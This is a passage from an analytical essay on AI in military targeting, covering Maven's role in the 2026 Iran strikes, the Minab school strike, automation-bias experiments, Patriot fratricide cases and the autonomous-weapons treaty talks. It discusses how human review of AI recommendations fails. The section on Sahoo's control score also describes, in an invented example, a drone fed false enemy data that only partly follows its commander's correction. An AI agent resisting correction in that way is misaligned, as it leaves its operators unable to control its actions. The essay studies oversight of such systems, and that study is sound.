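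Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, an Iraqi civilian, died in the February strikes. Moore's account establishes that AI helped to find some of the targets, but nobody has shown publicly that it helped to find the one where al-Rawi was killed. To find out, investigators would need a record of which detections went into each target file.

Maven spread quickly. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. By May 2025, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

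### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. After a month the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day.

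The software could have supplied many more targets. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), it could process about 1,000 a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Bombing a target also takes aircraft, munitions and people to review the files, but the spare capacity suggests that finding targets no longer held back the campaign. Manson worries that the steps before a commander's approval now move too fast for anyone to cross-check them.

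It is unclear how much the language models contributed to particular strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven at the time, although the Pentagon had just begun trying to drop the company. Press reports agree that staff used Claude through Maven during the war, but the Pentagon has not published any of Claude's answers or said which targets they affected.

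By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, O'Connor writes, citing Axios. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The software had produced the targets its users asked for, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

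### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, satellite pictures showed that builders had added walls and a separate entrance, and there was plenty of public information about the school.

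President Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that old targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data wrongly labelled the school as a military objective. Officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery from the geospatial agency. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to do so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

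The UN mission reported in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile aimed at the compound next door that missed (summarised in Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Americans had committed a war crime through recklessness, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It did not claim that they knew they were attacking a school.

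There is much less evidence about the role of AI than about the role of the old data. The most specific account comes from people involved in the Pentagon's review. They told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part.

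| Explanation | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old records listed the school as a military site | Strong: officials speaking to several newspapers, supported by the UN mission's findings |
| Maven recommended the site and staff trusted it too readily | Anonymous participants in the Pentagon's review; no official confirmation |
| Image recognition mistook the school for a military building | None made public |
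| A language model chose the school | None made public, and one analysis points the other way |

There is more than suspicion that Maven contributed, but no published finding that it did. Semafor's sources blame people, as does the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a person made the final decision. That view is consistent with what Bloomberg's sources say. Somebody failed to update a record, and a program then apparently put the school on a list that officers found convincing. The school might have been on the list without any software, but a slower staff with a shorter list might have left it out or looked at a new photograph.

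A review of the first day's targets was feasible, because the United States chose when the war began and a school is a fixed site that could be checked in advance. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each of 1,000 records with a recent satellite picture, 25 analysts could have finished in one ten-hour day. Some sites would have needed longer, but the school's playground and separate entrance would have been easy to see. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and on these facts that seems right whether or not Maven was involved.

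Members of Congress asked for the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3, and by November 26 they still had not published the findings.

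### Whether such systems reduce civilian harm

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about productivity. There are still good reasons to think the software could protect civilians. A commander who sees the civilian population and every available weapon on one map can choose a smaller bomb or a better moment. Analysts who no longer spend most of their day gathering data could use that time to check targets.

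Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, but that the military's civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site of the school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what staffs already do. If 1% of the records in a database are out of date, a list of 100 targets drawn from it would contain about one mistake, and a list of 13,000 would contain about 130.

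One disastrous strike cannot show that Maven made the campaign more dangerous. American forces killed civilians because of bad intelligence long before they had Maven, and it may have helped them avoid other mistakes in Iran. To find out, the Pentagon would have to compare civilian deaths per strike, with and without the software, for similar targets in similar places. Supporters could fairly call this the right comparison if the same 13,000 strikes would have happened anyway over a longer period. But if the software led commanders to order strikes they would otherwise have skipped, total deaths are the better measure, for the same reason as with Simpson and Müller's robots.

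Either comparison requires someone to count the dead. For Minab, the conflict-research group Airwars recorded names and ages from public sources over several months, while the Pentagon had not yet accepted responsibility (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Lewis considers the lack of such checks a bigger risk than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them. Software that can find a tank in a satellite picture could presumably also warn an officer that a target's file is years old and that someone has since built a wall around the site.

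## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Governments that use AI in targeting usually answer their critics by saying that a person decides. Israel's position, as described in the legal journal JUSTICE, is that the last word on using force belongs to a military commander alone. This is reassuring only if the person notices when a recommendation is wrong. There is some evidence on how often people notice, from soldiers' decades of work with automated air defences and from recent experiments that gave cadets and officers simulated AI advice.

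### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an *error of commission*) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an *error of omission*). For example, an officer might approve a strike on a mislabelled house, or an analyst might not look for a school beside the target because the software shows none.

Software can cause people to overlook things just by directing their attention. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a screen full of structures on which the software highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander may judge that building carefully and never consider the others.

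People make these errors partly because checking takes effort, which seems wasted when a machine is nearly always right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller share of them. People also dismiss warnings out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often stopped with an obscure error message until the operator pressed P to proceed. Operators did this so many times a day that one kept restarting the machine during a real fault and gave a patient several overdoses.

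The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than the alternative. It can also kill people, though it gets less attention.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The summary of the British inquiry, Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), makes it possible to follow what happened:

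1. Before the flight, the ground crew tested the aircraft's transponder, which answers coded radio queries to show that it is friendly. The transponder later failed, probably because it lost power, and the two airmen did not know.
2. The American Patriot battery below was missing its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic. It also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
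3. The Tornado began to descend. The Patriot's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria covered many missiles from around the world, including types that Iraq was not known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them.
4. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer.
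5. *The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.* The missile killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew decided to fire, and where the inquiry says that the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters.

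The American investigation found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, the case is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because the reviewers did their job as the Army had defined it. They also had little information that could contradict the computer. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers a transponder query, so the crew could not tell from the lack of a reply which one was coming.

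In early April, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). Breaking Defense reports that two of the war's eleven Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft. It quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, as concluding that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

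### The Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, has much the same modes as the Patriot. Either system can leave identification to people, identify targets and wait for an order to fire, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attribute the difference to the two services' habits. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave so little time, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, even when Aegis could do so alone, and warns them that the equipment may be faulty.

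The Navy's habits did not prevent a worse disaster in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had also hit another American ship the year before.

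The death tolls do not show that the Army's approach is safer, because the Tornado carried two people and the airliner 290, and nobody has published how many false alarms each service's crews caught. The approaches are also more alike under pressure than they look, and an Aegis crew might have fired on the Tornado too. The Navy instructed sailors in a 1991 training manual to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer correctly, but added that if time is short "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

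### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

Accidents show that reviewers sometimes fail, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy:

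1. They learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds with no time limit, finding out each time whether they were right.
2. In ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
3. After they answered, they usually received a second opinion. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and it was right or wrong at random. That makes eight conditions. In the ninth, no advice arrived.
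4. Those who received advice could keep their answer or change it.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI, and that those with more know its limits.

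The upper end of that curve is less certain because few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

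### Cadets, trainee officers and serving soldiers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For these figures they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer:

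| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were also, sensibly, nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or program, was well tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped. It may have, but they did not test this, and the cadets had volunteered and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The estimates in the last row do adjust for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

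The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems to count every round in which the advice was right and participants kept their original answer, even when that answer already matched the advice, so the true rate of rejection is probably much lower.

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian trainee officers a simulated remote-controlled gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those an image classifier produces. The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, participants were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle, and correct labels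 did not noticeably help. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants could see the object themselves. A study of this size could also have missed a modest effect.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. This gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the intelligence. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says they found no automation bias, but warns that this is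 one study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. But it measures their willingness to approve, not their ability to spot mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects a third of its targets at random will stop some wrongful strikes without recognising any errors.

### From an experiment to a real target list

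Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were reasonable stand-ins for military personnel because identifying aircraft is a fairly junior job. They later found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, which weakens that argument. Tests on civilians may therefore exaggerate the problem for trained officers. The lack of real stakes may also exaggerate it, if the Israeli participants' greater caution about deadly strikes carries over to war.

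Other features of the tests probably make people look better at catching errors than they would be in a headquarters. In the aircraft task, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer reviewing a target usually sees the recommendation first. Wrong advice was common, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas an officer whose software is right nine times in ten does not expect an error in the next file. Participants could check the advice by comparing a wing with a diagram, but an officer cannot tell from a picture of a man whether he belongs to Hamas. Participants also did not have to review a hundred files on a night shift while a commander asked for more targets.

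Questionnaires help less because they don't show what officers do with AI's advice. Lushenko, for example, surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023 and found that their stated trust in AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

Studies of individuals can also reveal only so much. Kahn and colleagues note that an army may tell staff, through its procedures, to trust a program more than it deserves. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, the short reviews in Gaza resulted largely from policy, and a more sceptical officer would have needed permission to spend longer.

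### What review does to the error rate

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, the rate that officers reported for Lavender. Reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. They may also reject a share *r* of the 900 sound ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then:

wrong share = 100 × (1 − *c*) / [100 × (1 − *c*) + 900 × (1 − *r*)]

| Share of errors caught (*c*) | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share if reviewers reject no sound targets | Wrong share if they reject 20% of sound targets |
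|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

In the top right cell, the approved list has a larger share of wrong targets than the list the software produced. Review improves the list only if reviewers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than sound ones (*c* greater than *r*). If the two rates are equal, review is no better than rejecting targets at random, which reduces wrongful strikes only by reducing the total number of strikes. If a commander still wants 1,000 approved targets and the staff ask the software for replacements, the reviewers in that cell would approve about 111 wrong targets, compared with 100 without review.

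Wrong rejections are also harmful. If reviewers wrongly rejected 20% of sound targets, an army would leave 180 of them alone, and some might be launchers that fire again the next day.

Reviewing 100 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes 33 minutes. At two hours each it takes 200 hours, or 25 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which a large army could afford. For 1,000 targets, about what American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, the figures are five and a half hours and 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than the 2,000 who staffed the American cell for urgent targets in 2003. (Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza were probably wrong.)

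No armed force has published its values of *c* and *r*, so outsiders cannot say how much a two-hour review would improve on a 20-second one.

### Meaningful human control as a standard

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the most developed account of what counts as real control. They set two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander sends a drone to destroy launchers without harming civilians, the drone has to behave differently when a school bus parks beside a launcher. The *tracing* condition requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold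 them responsible for the results.

Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon. The Patriot battery in Kuwait was there to shoot at Iraqi weapons, but its criteria also matched a friendly aircraft coming in to land, so it failed the tracking condition even though people fired the missile. It is doubtful that it met the tracing condition either, because the crew had not learned how the criteria could mislead them, and whoever wrote the criteria was not there that night. By contrast, a ship's gun that automatically fires only at incoming missiles might meet both conditions.

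This seems a better standard than asking whether a human was in the loop, but it is hard to apply. Software that enforced a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would be following its commander's reasons, but the two sides already disagree about whether those are the *relevant moral* reasons. The conditions also don't specify how much tracking or understanding is enough.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, tries to supply numbers for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The proposed "control quality score" runs from 0 to 1 and equals the lowest of six measures:

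- how closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the operator meant;
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction;
- how far its beliefs differ from the operator's;
- how much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo;
- how recently the agent and the operator compared notes;
- what share of a group of agents still responds coherently.

When the score falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they stop acting on their own. In an invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, so the drones may then take only reversible actions.

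Sahoo makes the useful point that control can weaken during a mission, so somebody should keep measuring it. The scheme is illustrated with made-up numbers, not a trial, and measuring whether a program has understood an order may be as difficult as writing an unambiguous one. Operators could also come to trust the score too much, another form of automation bias. Because the score measures obedience, an agent that perfectly carried out an order to bomb the wrong house would still score well.

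*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving machines more freedom, on the grounds that meaningful human control assumes close supervision and so holds armed forces back. It proposes that commanders state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the details to the machine, as many armies do with junior officers. But armies trust junior officers partly because they have trained them for years and can put them on trial. A commander who set limits for a machine would have to answer for how it interpreted them, and would need to know a good deal about how it interprets instructions.

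### Making review work

A minimum review time is the simplest remedy for rushed reviews, but an officer can comply by leaving a file open and doing something else. More time also doesn't stop people from trusting a faulty system. Britain's Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers by relying on faulty accounting software, even though nobody there had to decide within a minute.

Independent evidence probably catches more errors. If an analyst must find a second source for every target, and that source wrongly confirms one bad target in ten, the analyst catches 90% of the errors. If the second source relies on the same phone records as the software, it might wrongly confirm nine in ten, and the analyst would catch 10%. A rule requiring two sources should therefore specify what makes them independent. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the software's output,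 as participants in the aircraft experiments did.

*Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) recommends systems that "expose uncertainty" and encourage people to ask questions. The Israeli experiments suggest that more information affects decisions, though reducing people's distrust of software helps only if the software is trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

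Seeded tests are the most direct way to learn whether any of this works. A supervisor slips files with known errors into the queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 30 out of 50, *c* is about 0.6, give or take 14 percentage points. Adding files on targets known to be sound would give *r*. The army would need a reliable way to remove the planted files before anyone acted on them. It should also vary the quality of the software. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of people working with strong, mediocre and poor AI, which found that experts often struggle to recover from the AI's mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, and seeded-test results could be part of that certification.

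Audit logs come too late to help the first victims of an error. But they record review times and thresholds, and auditors can use them to spot an analyst who has not rejected anything for a month.

Limits on the pace of strikes address a harm that would remain even if reviewers caught every error. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require an army to attack them all, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find them. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this restraint. In Shereshevsky's example, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. If each strike also lawfully killed one civilian, these deaths would rise from 100 to more than 18,000 a year without a single mistake. One of the pair's suggestions is that, when civilians are at risk, armies should strike targets recommended by software only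 if those targets are high-value. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define and that the rule could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

### When waiting costs lives

Officers object that slow review also kills people. If the track over Kuwait had been a real missile, a Patriot crew that waited to make sure might have died.

How long a review should last depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose that a launcher fires every 20 minutes and kills two people each time, and that there is a one in ten chance that the vehicle on the screen is really a van with five civilians inside. Striking at once would wrongly kill 0.5 people on average. A two-hour review would let a real launcher fire six more times and kill 12 people, or 10.8 on average after allowing for the chance that it is a van. A two-minute check with another drone would cost about 0.18 lives. If it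 caught half of the mistakes, it would save 0.25. (The law does not let commanders simply trade lives in this way, but it does ask them what care is feasible.)

The objection is therefore strong against requiring a two-hour check before striking a launcher, weaker against requiring a two-minute check, and very weak when the target will still be there tomorrow. An army could set different minimum checks for urgent and planned strikes. Staff under pressure would be tempted to mark every strike urgent, but a log of when each bomb fell would show which strikes could have waited.

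## The treaty talks, from the 2023 United Nations vote to the 2026 Geneva mandate

No international rule requires armies to set a minimum review time, so an army that sets one can drop it in the next war. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, and in November 2026 the countries at the Geneva talks agreed to start drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

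### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which countries accept separately. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Treaty supporters want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

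Members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries can block a proposal by objecting. A government can dislike a text and still let it through. The advantage of consensus is that any rule that passes has the consent of the countries most likely to build the weapons, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all members.

The system worked in 1995, when members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. It worked less well for anti-personnel mines. Members tightened the rules in 1996 but could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one elsewhere, and they signed it 14 months later. Norway led a similar effort to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2011 about 50 countries, many of which had already accepted the full ban, used their veto to block a weaker CCW protocol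 on cluster munitions that the United States supported.

The newest protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### What the talks had produced by the end of 2022

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. After three such meetings, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and is open to any member.

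In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not define autonomous weapons or prohibit any. At a review conference in December 2021, many governments asked for treaty negotiations, but the conference did not reach consensus, and the expert talks continued.

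The Group of Governmental Experts met for ten days in 2022. GGE on LAWS (2022) records that three of the first five days were informal and that the group adopted its agenda only in July. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two weeks before the March session, had delayed the agenda.

### 2023, from Belén to New York

Treaty supporters began 2023 by working outside the CCW. In February, Costa Rica hosted more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries, which adopted the Belén communiqué, named after the town where they met. They called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, and for meaningful human control. None of these countries was a leading maker of armed drones, which limits the effect of their commitment. They still have a legitimate interest, because a country that cannot build such weapons may still be attacked with them.

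Governments submitted rival drafts at the experts' March meeting in Geneva. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed "draft articles" that would prohibit autonomous weapons incapable of lawful use, such as those designed to attack civilians. They did not intend the articles to become a treaty. Pakistan proposed a binding instrument that would ban weapons operating without human control. The State of Palestine also submitted a text, and by May Argentina and a group of other countries had drafted a sixth protocol.

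The report the experts adopted in May had the outline of a *two-tier approach*, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Under the first tier, states must not use weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Under the second, they should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators.

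The first tier is nearly circular, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. It would add something only if it described the forbidden weapons by features an engineer could check, such as targeting people or being impossible to switch off. The second tier is more useful, because a limit on duration and area could rule out a drone that searches a province for a month. But the limits apply only "where necessary", so each government can decide whether it needs one.

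On October 5 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that must not be crossed.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on December 22, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Austria led the drafting. The resolution stressed the urgency of the subject and asked Guterres to collect governments' views in a report. It did not call for a treaty, which helps explain why the United States voted for it. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China, Israel, Iran and Turkey were among those that abstained.

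Russia and India objected mainly to holding talks outside the CCW, where each of them has a veto. They argued that the CCW had the right mix of military, legal and technical experts, and that a second process in New York would undermine it. They had a point, because a majority in the General Assembly could write a treaty that the main military powers would ignore.

In between, on November 17, the CCW's members gave the experts a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (decision reproduced in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so both sides could accept the wording.

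### What the governments want

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians, limit how long and how widely they operate, and require a person who can intervene. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants much the same.

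These proposals would fill a gap in existing law. A commander must take feasible precautions, but no treaty specifies how much the commander must know in advance about where a weapon will strike. Governments can therefore set different standards even when they are careful, and a careless government can claim to have a standard when it doesn't. In September 2026 Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Supporters also cite the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it, though this example slightly overstates their case because few armies badly wanted blinding lasers.

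American governments have preferred existing law and voluntary guidance to a new treaty. They argue that the law of war forbids certain effects whatever weapon produces them, so it already covers new weapons. Software changes quickly, and a treaty that fixed its definitions in 2027 might forbid a safer system in 2032. If a guided weapon with good recognition software would kill fewer civilians than artillery, banning it would do harm. Voluntary guidance can be revised as software changes, but a government can also drop it whenever it likes. The Pentagon's current rewriting of its own directive is a fair example of why others want firmer rules.

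Russia went further at the same September meeting, where its delegate said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that the weapons had big advantages, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India has argued that binding rules are premature while countries disagree about what they would cover, and has warned against stigmatising a technology. A country with armed rivals on its borders has reason to be careful about giving up a weapon it may need, especially if nobody can check what the rivals are doing. The argument that rules are premature is weaker, because treaty definitions are usually settled during negotiations.

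China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It would define unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn by interacting with their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with all five features would be terrible, but probably no general would want one. China could join such a ban without giving up anything it is known to be building.

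### Deciding which weapons a treaty would cover

By the end of 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a description. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition. The practical differences between the proposals appear when one applies them to particular machines:

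| Machine | Autonomous weapon under the experts' wording? | ICRC proposal | Banned by China's five features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's Phalanx gun, firing at missiles | Yes, in automatic mode | Allowed within limits | No, the crew can stop it |
| A drone like the V2U, searching alone for vehicles | Yes, if it picks the vehicle | Allowed only away from civilians, and banned if its effects are unpredictable | Probably not, as it is not known to learn in flight |
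| A drone searching alone for soldiers | Yes | Banned | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A program like Lavender that scores people | No, it fires nothing | Not covered | No |

The word "and" could create a loophole. A government whose drone searches for trucks might argue that an officer had already "identified" the targets by telling the drone to look for trucks on a certain road, and that the drone only selected among them. If negotiators accepted that argument, the definition would exclude much of what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon. Using "or" would cover more machines, including software that identifies a target for a pilot, which almost nobody wants to ban.

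### Whether to ban weapons that target people

A ban on targeting people would be the clearest new rule, and the case for it is practical as well as moral. A tank is a military object whoever is in it, but a person's status depends on what they are doing. Recognition software can find a human shape much more easily than it can tell a fighter from a farmer or detect a surrender.

Opponents reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that it would be odd to let a drone destroy a truck with eight soldiers in it but not attack the same soldiers walking beside it. It is odd. The rule makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes than as a judgement about who deserves to die, because the truck is easier to recognise and soldiers who want to surrender can get out of it. (They may not have time.)

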